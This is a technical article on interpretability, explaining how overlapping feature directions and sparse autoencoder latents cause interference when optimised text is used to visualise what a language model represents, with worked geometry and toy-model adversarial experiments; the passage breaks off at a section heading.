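# Interference between overlapping feature directions when visualising what language models represent

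## What it means to visualise a feature in a language model

Feature visualisation is a technique for finding out what a part of a neural network responds to. The researcher builds an input that makes this part respond as strongly as possible, then examines it. In an image model, the input is a picture. In a language model, it is a short and often odd text, and the part under study is usually a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. These directions overlap, so a text can raise the response of one direction by activating features that belong to others. This effect is called interference, and a reader who does not know about it may misread the text.

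### Activation vectors and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result back to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, which makes it a natural place to look for what the model represents.

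An activation vector is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Several of the studies below use Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. It has 26 layers, and its activation vectors have 2,304 entries, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026).

Single entries of such a vector rarely mean anything clear by themselves. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the alternative that most of this work assumes. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is about magnets". Each feature has a direction, written here as a unit vector $d_i$, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are active:

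$$x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + \dots$$

The number $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and it is zero when the feature is absent. The dot product of $x$ with the magnets direction, called the direction's readout, estimates how strongly the magnets feature is present.

Older evidence that features are directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that models assign to single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". For large models this is still a hypothesis, and it may not fit everything they represent. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses days and months, which seem to lie on circles rather than along single directions. Whether these are exceptions is disputed, since correlated one-dimensional features compressed into a layer could also produce a circle.

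### Why the directions overlap

A space of $m$ dimensions can hold at most $m$ directions that are all perpendicular to one another. A sheet of paper has two dimensions, so a third direction drawn on it can't be perpendicular to both of the first two. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if the angle is more than 90 degrees. Five directions spread evenly over the sheet each have an overlap of about 0.31 with their nearest neighbours. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so some of the feature directions must overlap.

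High-dimensional spaces are much roomier than paper. The number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues point out. But the overlap cannot vanish for every pair. Shi and colleagues give the floor, known as the Welch bound: among $d$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least

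$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}.$$

Fitting 16,384 directions into the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B forces an overlap of only about 0.02 between the most overlapping pair. If two learned directions overlap by 0.3, something other than a lack of room must explain it.

A model can tolerate overlap between features as long as few of them are active at once. This is usually the case, since a text about magnets, for example, is rarely also about tax law. When one feature is active, many others appear very slightly active, and the model can filter out signals that small. Interference becomes a problem when many overlapping features are active together.

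Elhage and colleagues showed directly that small networks represent more features than they have dimensions. For language models, the evidence is stronger at the output than in the layers between input and output. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has to score more than 128,000 possible next tokens from a vector of only 4,096 numbers. For the layers in between, the evidence is less direct. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on the Pythia family of language models in which the sum of three neurons picked out one compound word almost perfectly, although such neurons also respond to unrelated phrases. The experimenters took this as a sign of superposition, but they did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons.

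A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic, and a neuron can be polysemantic even when the feature directions do not overlap. Suppose two features are stored along perpendicular axes, one per neuron, and both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not interfere. Interference depends on the angles between feature directions, regardless of how those directions align with the neurons.

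### Sparse autoencoders

The directions in a trained model are unknown, and researchers have to estimate them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Lieberum and colleagues write it as two formulas:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

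The encoder first multiplies $x$ by the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, whose rows are directions, to get a readout along each one, and adds a constant from $b_{\text{enc}}$. Then $\sigma$ applies a threshold. Lieberum and colleagues use the JumpReLU, which gives every unit its own threshold. With a threshold of 2, a value of 1.9 becomes 0 and a value of 2.1 stays 2.1. The result is the sparse code $f(x)$, a long list that is almost entirely zeros. The decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original vector.

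Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty proportional to the number of nonzero entries in $f(x)$. The SAE must therefore balance describing each vector accurately against using few of its directions at a time.

Each unit of the SAE is called a latent. It has an encoder direction, used to compute how active the latent is, and a decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Lieberum and colleagues start training with the two directions aligned, then let them diverge. The set of all decoder directions is the dictionary. For Gemma 2 2B, their smallest dictionaries have 16,384 latents, about seven for every dimension of the model's activations, and their largest have about a million.

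The word "latent" distinguishes the directions a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from the features the model is supposed to contain. This distinction is useful because researchers choose the dictionary's size, so it doesn't show how many features the model has. Shi and colleagues also report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A latent is a candidate feature, and researchers still have to find out what it responds to.

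### Searching a corpus or building an input

There are two main ways to visualise what a latent represents. One is dataset search, which runs the model over a large body of text and records the passages that activate the latent most. If the top passages all concern magnets, the researcher labels the latent "magnets". This takes a lot of computation, but one pass covers thousands of latents, so the method suits large surveys much better than the study of a single direction. It can only return passages that are in the corpus. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) also notes that if a topic and a language happen to occur together in the corpus, the passages cannot show which of the two the latent responds to.

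Feature visualisation builds the input instead. The idea goes back to work on image models in 2009, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) presented its best-known form in *Feature Visualization*. They started from an image of random noise, calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen neuron, and adjusted the pixels step by step so that the neuron responded more. Their main argument for the method was that it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies those causes in a dataset.

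The same article gives two warnings that also apply to text. First, some neurons yielded strange mixtures, including one that responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Second, optimising the image without constraints produced noisy, high-frequency patterns that excite the neuron strongly but do not occur in real photographs. Olah and colleagues got recognisable pictures only after adding constraints that kept the image closer to a natural one. However, the closer the search stays to natural images, the more it reintroduces their misleading correlations.

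The method is harder to apply to text because words, unlike pixels, can't change gradually. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) explain that a pixel can shift gradually from green to red, but there is nothing between the words "green" and "red". Researchers can adjust the continuous vectors that represent words inside the model, but the result may not be close to the vector of any real token. Bäuerle and Wexler therefore fed BERT, a language model from Google, weighted mixtures of tokens and slowly forced each mixture to settle on a single token. This worked for some neurons but not others. In one run, the word "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but the procedure had almost discarded it early on, leaving a choice between word fragments that hardly activated the neuron.

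*Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) succeeded by swapping whole tokens in and out instead of optimising a continuous input. The method used gradients only to suggest promising swaps, and it favoured prompts to which the language model assigned high probability. On Pythia 12B, it found prompts that activated neurons more strongly than any passage in a dataset search. The paper left SAE latents to future work. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) argue in *ContextBench* that latents make better targets than neurons, since each latent ideally corresponds to one concept.

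### What a high score can hide

For a chosen latent $i$, the goal of the search is to find the prompt that maximises $f_i$. Any text that raises $f_i$ helps meet this goal, whether or not it relates to what the latent means. For example, latent 154 in one of the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B is active on text about magnets and their properties. A prompt optimised for this latent will probably mention magnets, but it may also contain other text that raises the latent's activation.

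Cardoso and colleagues print a hard-to-interpret prompt that they optimised for two latents at once, the magnets latent and one that fires on "syn". "Magnetism" is there for the first and "syn" for the second. The rest consists of "currently", an opening bracket and the string "determinediuminium". The prompt alone doesn't show whether these are useful context, activate overlapping directions, or are just leftovers that the search never replaced.

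Suppose a search for the magnets latent alone returns a text that mentions magnets and a superhero. Both features may be active, with overlapping directions. The readout is then the magnets feature's strength plus the superhero feature's strength times the overlap. With an overlap of 0.3, a magnets feature at strength 5 and a superhero feature at strength 10 give a readout of 8, of which 3 comes from the superhero feature. In this case, the latent stands for magnets, and including superheroes in its label would be wrong.

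A feature's readout can also be spurious, meaning that it is positive when the feature is not active. For example, a superhero feature at strength 20 gives a magnets readout of 6 even with no magnets feature active. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), a study of toy models, notes that spurious activations become more likely as the overlap grows more positive. The threshold in an SAE removes this leakage when it is small, but a search that keeps raising the score can in principle push the leakage over the threshold. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) treats the same difficulty as a philosophical one, because anyone who describes a meaning as a set of active features needs a way to tell the features that matter from noise.

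Interference may not be needed to explain a text that mentions both magnets and electric motors. The two subjects are related, so both features can be active even if their directions are perpendicular. The motor feature then adds nothing to the magnets readout. The word "motor" may still increase that readout by making it clearer that "magnet" means the physical object, and in that case the word is evidence about what the magnets feature represents.

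Overlap and joint occurrence are thus separate quantities, and *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) combines them in a measure called "effective interference". For two latents, it is the product of their overlap, how often they are active together, and the typical size of their activations when they are. Two directions that overlap heavily but never fire together score zero. This makes sense for ordinary text, but it could understate interference in optimised prompts, because a search can find combinations of features that don't occur in any corpus. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* makes this point about adversarial inputs, and it should hold for any input optimised against the model's internals.

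Shared subject matter can itself make directions overlap, so the distinction is not sharp. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) used small models that compress records of which words occur in passages of internet text. Features that tended to occur together had directions that reinforced each other. If the same happens in language models, the motor direction may overlap with the magnets direction because the two subjects often occur together. Its contribution to the magnets readout would then be interference by definition, but also partly informative.

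Cardoso and colleagues list interference between non-orthogonal latent directions among the difficulties particular to visualising features in language models, along with the enormous number of possible token sequences and a search that easily gets stuck. They expect interference to matter most for prompts that reach only low activations. Their experiments measure how high the activations go, how reliable the gradients are as a guide, and how well human raters can recognise the pattern in the resulting text, but they do not measure interference.

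## Why maximising one direction also rewards its neighbours

Interference follows from simple geometry, so we can calculate how large it could become before running any search. The illustrative calculations below assume that the features, their directions and their strengths are known, which is true for small models built for the purpose but not for language models.

### The readout formula

Let $d_1$ be the target, the direction whose readout the search tries to maximise. Since an activation vector $x$ is a weighted sum of feature directions, and the dot product of a unit vector with itself is 1, the readout is

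$$d_1 \cdot x = a_1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} a_j\,(d_1 \cdot d_j).$$

The first term is the target feature's strength. The sum is the interference, to which every other feature adds its strength times its overlap with the target. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to explain how tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier fail.

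A feature with a negative overlap lowers the readout, so high-scoring prompts tend not to activate it. The search uses only the total readout, which doesn't show which features produced it.

Shi and colleagues add a residual term for the part of a real activation vector that the listed features don't describe. This residual can be large, and it can also raise or lower the readout. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. The SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

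### Three directions in a plane

The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

Let $d_1$ stand for magnets, $d_2$ for superheroes and $d_3$ for tax law, and let no strength be negative. The magnets direction is 60 degrees from each of the others, so both overlaps are 1/2. Superheroes and tax law are 120 degrees apart and have an overlap of −1/2. The magnets readout is therefore

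$$d_1 \cdot x = a_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_3.$$

Shi and colleagues study a similar arrangement, with all three directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active in their arrangement, the other two readouts are negative, so a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the interference completely. In the magnets example the interference is positive, so a plain ReLU leaves it in place.

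If the strengths can grow without limit, so can the readout. The best mixture therefore depends on what limits them.

Suppose first that the squares of the strengths must add up to 1. The pure target, with strengths (1, 0, 0), scores 1. Raising superheroes to 0.1 lowers the magnets strength only from 1 to 0.995 but adds 0.05 to the readout, for a total of about 1.045. Mixing raises the score because the first small amount of a neighbour barely reduces the target's strength. The best mixture is (0.816, 0.408, 0.408), which scores 1.22, a third of which is interference.

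The result changes if the strengths themselves must add up to 1. Moving 0.1 from magnets to superheroes then loses 0.1 and gains 0.05, so the score is highest when only magnets is active. If each strength can reach 1 regardless of the others, switching on all three features gives the highest score, which is 2, and half of that comes from interference.

The sum-of-squares result extends to any number of features. Write $c_j$ for the overlap of feature $j$ with the target, and leave out the features whose overlap is negative. The readout is then the dot product of the list of strengths with the list $(1, c_2, c_3, \dots)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is largest when the two lists are proportional, so the best achievable readout is

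$$\sqrt{1 + \sum_{j} c_j^2}.$$

The pure target scores 1, so this number is also the gain from mixing. The best mixture activates each neighbour in proportion to its overlap with the target. Stevinson and colleagues use the same inequality to derive the most effective small change to the input of a simple classifier. Each input changes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and the difference between the wrong and right class directions. Experiments can test this prediction in small models because the models' features are known.

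### Neighbours that imitate the target

The three directions also satisfy $d_2 + d_3 = d_1$. A text with superheroes and tax law each at strength 1, and no magnets, therefore produces the same activation vector as a text with only magnets at strength 1, so no calculation on the vector can tell the two texts apart.

Elhage and colleagues describe how one activation vector has several possible decompositions when more features are active than a layer can keep apart. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that recovering many feature strengths from a much shorter vector is possible only if most of the strengths are zero. An SAE relies on this sparsity. Its training penalises extra active latents, so it should describe the vector (1, 0) as one unit of magnets instead of one unit each of superheroes and tax law. This is a sensible guess for ordinary text,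 where few features are active together, but it may be wrong for an optimised prompt.

The language model may not do any better. Whatever a later layer computes from this vector alone will be the same for both texts, although the model may still distinguish them using the vectors at other tokens. Such a prompt would misrepresent what the magnets latent usually stands for, but it would also be a real example of an input that the model, at that token, cannot distinguish from a text about magnets.

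A direction is much harder to copy exactly in a large space. In 2,304 dimensions, it generally takes 2,304 other features, all active in precise proportions. A rough copy takes far fewer. Suppose 20 neighbours each have an overlap of 0.3 with the target, and their remaining components are perpendicular to one another. If each neighbour is active at strength 1 and the target is absent, the readout is 6 and the cosine between the activation vector and the target direction is 0.81.

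### How small overlaps add up

The Welch bound gives a lower bound on the largest overlap between directions in a dictionary, and a closely related argument gives a lower bound on the typical overlap.

Take $d$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions and put all their overlaps in a table with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Each direction has an overlap of 1 with itself, so the diagonal entries add up to $d$, and so do the eigenvalues of the table. At most $m$ of these eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in $m$ dimensions. The squared entries of the table add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when $m$ eigenvalues are equal to $d/m$. That smallest sum is $d^2/m$. Subtracting the $d$ ones on the diagonal gives the bound that Shi and colleagues state:

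$$\sum_{i \neq j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

Dividing by the number of ordered pairs, $d(d-1)$, and taking the square root gives the root-mean-square overlap. Its minimum is the expression already given for the largest overlap, and it approaches $1/\sqrt{m}$ as the dictionary grows. In Gemma 2 2B, this limit is $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48$, or about 0.021. The minimum is already 0.019 for 16,384 latents, so a larger dictionary hardly raises it but does give each direction more neighbours.

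The gain from mixing depends heavily on the number of neighbours. At the minimum overlap, a direction's squared overlaps with all the others sum to $d/m - 1$ on average, which is 6.1 for 16,384 latents and 433 for a million. If half of this sum comes from positive overlaps, the formula gives a gain of about 2 for the smaller dictionary and about 15 for the larger one. Even at the minimum overlap, the best mixture could therefore consist mostly of interference. These estimates assume that a prompt can set every feature strength freely, which no text can do.

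*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains that such small contributions rarely cause trouble on ordinary inputs because they mostly cancel. Someone who coordinates the active features can make them add up instead. With 300 features at strength 1, each with an overlap of 0.02 or −0.02, the total is typically about 0.35 if the signs are random and 6 if all the overlaps are positive.

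Large interference is hard to rule out. Shi and colleagues note that if at most $k$ features are active and none is stronger than 1, the interference cannot exceed $k$ times the largest overlap in the dictionary. With 20 active features, keeping this limit at or below 0.1 requires every overlap to be at most 0.005. By the Welch bound, a dictionary with at least twice as many directions as dimensions needs about 20,000 dimensions or more to meet this condition. Gemma 2 2B has too few dimensions for this guarantee, although its actual interference may be far below the limit.

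Researchers use the word coherence for several summaries of the overlaps in a dictionary. Shi and colleagues use it for the largest overlap, ignoring the sign. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use the mean squared overlap over all pairs:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2.$$

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* instead finds each direction's largest overlap, again ignoring the sign, and averages the results. In the three-vector example, the largest overlap and the average of the largest overlaps are both 0.5, and the mean squared overlap is 0.25.

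The mean squared overlap and the average of each latent's largest overlap can differ greatly in a large dictionary. Miller and colleagues work with 65,536 latents in Gemma 2 2B, for which the smallest possible mean squared overlap is about 0.00042. Suppose every latent in a dictionary near this minimum gained one neighbour with an overlap of 0.9. The mean squared overlap would rise by only about 3%, because it averages over each latent's overlaps with all 65,535 others, but the average largest overlap would rise to 0.9. The mean squared overlap can therefore be close to its minimum even when every latent has a neighbour that could easily take over an optimised prompt.

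### Why text cannot set features freely

Only some of these mixtures can occur, because a prompt has to produce them. Templeton and colleagues found that fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, out of dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million. Part of this sparsity comes from the penalty used in training the SAEs, and an optimised prompt could well activate more latents than ordinary text does. When few features can be active, a handful of close neighbours matters more than hundreds of distant ones. With 300 active features, the formula gives a gain of only 1.06 if the 299 neighbours each have an overlap of 0.021, whereas 20 neighbours that each have an overlap of 0.3 give a gain of 1.67.

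The number of possible prompts is another limit. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{51}$ ten-token prompts, but there are about $10^{66}$ ways to choose 20 active latents from 16,384. Nearly all of these combinations therefore have no ten-token prompt that produces them, even ignoring how strong each latent should be.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, reach a related conclusion about steering, in which researchers add a vector directly to a model's activations. They prove, under assumptions they consider realistic, that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the resulting activations. A prompt might still come close, but in tests on three language models, their searches for matching prompts ended far from the steered activations. So even when a mixture of features is easy to write as a vector, there may be no text that produces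 it.

The meanings of words also link features. A word that activates the superhero feature may also activate several others and weaken the magnets feature, and the search cannot select one of these effects without the rest. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* analyses the extreme case of features so strongly correlated that they vary in no more independent ways than the layer has dimensions. Their overlaps then follow the correlations, and each feature helps to reconstruct the others. A calculation that varies each feature's strength separately does not describe such a layer.

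Errors can also build up between the text and the activation vector because, as Gorton and Lewis point out, interference in one layer can activate features that the next layer receives as input. For example, a mixture of other features might cause an early layer to write the magnets direction into the residual stream even though the text has nothing to do with magnets. The readout formula at the layer under study would count this as signal, and checking the overlaps at that layer alone would not reveal the error.

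The fixed sum, the fixed sum of squares and the separate limits on each strength are therefore only stand-ins for the limits that text imposes, and nobody has shown which is closest. The formulas show that interference can raise a score, but how much it does so in a language model has to be measured.

### What the search maximises

The target score can take several forms. The simplest is the dot product of the activation vector with the latent's decoder direction. Another is the pre-activation, which is the dot product with the encoder direction plus a bias. A third is the latent's activation, which is the pre-activation after the threshold is applied. A fourth is the cosine between the activation vector and the decoder direction, which is their dot product divided by the length of the activation vector.

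The table applies these scores to the three-vector example. For simplicity, the encoder and decoder directions are equal. In one column, the pre-activation is the dot product minus a bias of 0.6, and a ReLU is applied to it. In another, there is no bias, so the pre-activation is the dot product itself, and a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.6 is applied.

| Strengths of magnets, superheroes, tax law | Dot product | ReLU, bias −0.6 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.6 | Cosine |
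|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.816, 0.408, 0.408 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 1.22 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 1 |

Either a bias or a threshold can remove the interference from a single neighbour at strength 1. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs for cases like this, where the pre-activation is low but still positive when the feature is absent. A negative bias removes these false positives but also shrinks every true activation, here from 1 to 0.4. The JumpReLU threshold removes them without this shrinkage.

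Neither helps once the interference is strong enough. The superheroes feature at strength 2 gets through both and scores the same as the real magnets feature at strength 1. Training sets the thresholds using ordinary text. In the JumpReLU method, the threshold settles where, for inputs right at the threshold, the average improvement in reconstruction equals the sparsity penalty for one more active latent. This balance may not hold for prompts optimised to cross the threshold.

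Adding a bias or a threshold does not change the order of the scores above the threshold, so a text with a higher pre-activation than another also has a higher activation. Maximising the activation therefore gives the same best prompt as maximising the pre-activation, provided that prompt clears the threshold. The two differ mainly below the threshold, where the activation is always zero and gives the search no guidance.

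*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) separates detecting whether a feature is present from estimating its strength. The encoder uses the same direction for both tasks but gives each its own bias and scale, and the paper shows that this is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder. Interference along the shared direction therefore affects both tasks.

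Changing the encoder direction can reduce interference from a particular neighbour. In the example, the encoder direction (1, −0.577) still gives magnets a weight of 1 and gives superheroes a weight of 0, but it gives tax law a weight of 1, up from 0.5 with $d_1$. This trade-off is unavoidable because $d_2 + d_3 = d_1$, so the weights on superheroes and tax law must add up to the weight on magnets. In a larger space, an encoder can do more to avoid the neighbours that cause the most errors in its training data. When the score is a latent's activation, the relevant overlaps are therefore those between its encoder direction and the other latents' decoder directions.

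A better estimate of feature strengths does not necessarily produce a better visualisation. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout reduces the total squared error of the plain dot product by a factor of $d/m$ when the directions are spread as evenly as possible and all features vary independently by the same amount. This factor is 1.5 in the three-vector example, where the best readout for magnets is $d_1$ multiplied by two thirds. The scaling lowers the error by shrinking the estimates, so it does not change the ranking of prompts.

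The cosine distinguishes the superhero feature at strength 2, which scores 0.5, from the pure target, which scores 1. It also prevents a prompt from scoring well merely because its activation vector is long. Templeton and colleagues rescale all their activation vectors by a single constant, so some remain longer than others. However, the cosine does not distinguish the target from a perfect imitation, and it does not depend on strength, so magnets at strength 0.01 with nothing else active would also score 1.

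Some of these failures come from looking at one readout at a time. The vectors for magnets at strength 1 and superheroes at strength 2 are (1, 0) and (1, 1.73). Both have the same magnets readout, but the second coordinate shows that superheroes are the better explanation for the second vector. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* calls this "explaining away" and illustrates it with wet grass, which could mean rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain is more likely and the sprinkler less so. The paper proves that, when features are either on or off and there is random noise, no function of one readout can give the exact probability that the target is on if its direction overlaps another without being parallel to it. This limit applies to encoders that compute each latent from a single readout, including ReLU and JumpReLU encoders.

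A TopK SAE, the kind Miller and colleagues use, does compare latents. It keeps only the $K$ latents with the highest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. With $K = 1$ in the example, superheroes at strength 2 give a readout of 2 along their own direction and 1 along the magnets direction, so the magnets latent stays off. When superheroes and tax law are both present at strength 1, the readout is 0.5 along each of their own directions and 1 along the magnets direction. The SAE then activates only the magnets latent, although magnets are the only one of the three features that is absent.

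### Why low activations are the most doubtful

Cardoso and colleagues expect interference to matter most at low activations. The readout formula supports this if neighbours can contribute only a limited amount. Suppose they can add at most 3 to the readout. Interference then makes up to about 6% of the total when the target feature has a strength of 50, up to 38% at a strength of 5, and up to 75% at a strength of 1.

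A weak result can also mean that the search never found a text expressing the target feature. In that case, neighbours or the residual are more likely to have raised the score.

A high activation does not prove that interference is small. With a fixed sum of squares, the best mixture in the three-vector example gets a third of its score from interference, whether that score is 1.22 or 122. The share falls at high activations only if the neighbours stop growing while the target keeps growing. This seems plausible for text, since a prompt that is more clearly about magnets has less room for superheroes and tax law, but the geometry does not guarantee it.

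## Experiments in small models whose features are known

Researchers can check the formula for the best mixture only where they know the feature directions, which in practice means small models or the final layer of a classifier. Most of the relevant experiments are about adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies after a change too small to affect how a person would classify them. An optimiser usually finds this change, as in feature visualisation, so the experiments show what optimisation does when directions overlap. All of them use artificial data or images.

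### Raising one feature through its neighbours

Elhage and colleagues ran the earliest test in their 2022 work on toy models. Their model compresses a list of feature strengths into a shorter activation vector and is trained to recover the list. It estimates each strength by taking the readout along that feature's direction, adding a bias and applying a ReLU. The model stores more features when they are rarer in the training data, so the experimenters could control the amount of superposition by changing how rare the features were.

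Shi and colleagues calculated the attack from the model's weights instead of searching for it. For each feature, they found the change to the input that would move that feature's readout most, capping its size at a tenth of the average input's length. Such a change moves every other feature in proportion to its overlap with the target, as does the best mixture under a fixed sum of squares. They then kept whichever change did the most damage. They report that as superposition formed, the model became more than three times as vulnerable.

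Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Across their models, the number of features per dimension correlated with vulnerability at about 0.99. They also tried a more ordinary attack, a single step along the gradient of the reconstruction error, on 30 models trained on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

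The dip probably occurs because opposite directions have an overlap of −1, so the ReLU removes the interference between them. Opposite directions are just as harmless in visualisation, but a coherence measure that ignores the sign gives them the worst possible score, so it can overstate the risk of interference in an optimised input.

Making features rarer also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability, which makes models harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should work against the trend they found, because rarer features leave fewer ReLUs open to attack.

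### A task with a known right answer

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they could recompute the right answer after any change to the input. The input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, divided into one block per class. The right answer is the class whose block has the largest sum. The network first compresses the list into an activation vector with fewer entries than there are classes, then computes a score for each class from this vector. Both steps are linear. The trained networks choose the right class more than 95% of the time.

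An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's choice without changing the right answer. This excludes attacks that add enough evidence for another class to make that class the right answer.

Let $W_e$ be the matrix that compresses the input, and let $w_j$ and $w_k$ be the directions along which the network reads classes $j$ and $k$. Among all changes $\delta$ of a given length, the one that most increases the score of $k$ relative to $j$ is

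$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

Each input changes in proportion to the dot product of its direction with $w_k - w_j$. In the trained networks, evidence for a class enters along nearly the same direction as the network's readout direction for that class. Evidence for an unrelated third class therefore also changes if its direction overlaps more with the direction of one competing class than with that of the other.

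This can make the network misclassify an input. Suppose it represents three classes in two dimensions, with magnets at (1, 0), tax law at (0, 1) and superheroes at (0.71, −0.71). The input contains 0.25 of evidence for magnets, 0.50 for tax law and none for superheroes, so the network correctly classifies it as tax law. The best change of length 0.2 towards magnets adds 0.10 to magnets, takes 0.10 from tax law and adds 0.14 to superheroes. Tax law still has more evidence than magnets, 0.40 against 0.35. But the superhero evidence raises the magnets score to 0.45 and lowers the tax law score to 0.30, so the network now classifies the input as magnets.

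If superheroes were at (0.71, 0.71) instead, they would overlap equally with magnets and tax law, and the best change would leave superheroes alone. Stevinson and colleagues use the same pair of arrangements to show that the number of features and dimensions doesn't determine an attack. In the second arrangement, a search that maximises only the magnets readout would still gain 0.71 from each unit of superheroes, because no competing class cancels the gain. An attack on a classifier can therefore leave out neighbouring features that would interfere with a visualisation.

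### Does gradient search find the predicted change?

Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the results of projected gradient descent, a standard attack. It takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, and after each step shrinks the total change if it has become too large. They used 50 steps and five restarts, and trained five networks of each size. The cosine between the change the attack found and the predicted change was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random changes, the cosine averaged zero. When a bias and a ReLU were added to the class scores, the cosines for the two larger sizes were 0.96 and 0.92.

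These matches can occur without overlap. In a linear network with the usual training loss, the gradient is exactly $W_e^{\top}$ times an average of the differences $w_c - w_j$, weighted by the probability that the network assigns to each class $c$. When one rival class is far more probable than the others, the gradient therefore points almost exactly along the predicted change, even if all the class directions are perpendicular. The matches confirm that the search finds the best mixture, but evidence that overlap makes the attacks succeed has to come from the controls.

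In the first control, the network had as many dimensions as classes and learned perpendicular class directions. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any of the sizes tested. Evidence for a third class could no longer affect the network's choice between two others, so any change large enough to alter that choice also altered the right answer. Shi and colleagues point out that this control changes the width of the layer relative to the number of classes. It could not keep that ratio fixed and remove only the overlap, because a layer cannot store more features than it has dimensions without overlap.

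The second control kept the width fixed and added classes. The table gives the percentage of inputs the network still classified correctly under attack.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robustness falls steeply along each row, although adding classes also makes the task harder. When classes outnumber dimensions, the wider networks do better at the same ratio of classes to dimensions, possibly because the overlaps are smaller. With four classes per dimension, the bound derived earlier puts the root-mean-square overlap at no less than 0.65 in two dimensions and 0.40 in five.

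The third control is the most useful for visualisation. During training, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction perpendicular to all the others, which still overlapped with each other. Attacks between the other classes left this class's inputs unchanged. All the classes were in the same network, so neither its width nor the difficulty of the task can explain why the attacks changed some classes' inputs but not this one's. If optimised prompts behave the same way, interference at that layer should not cause a feature perpendicular to the target to appear in the prompt. The feature could still appear for other reasons, such as helping the model recognise the target's subject.

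### Correlated data and attacks that transfer

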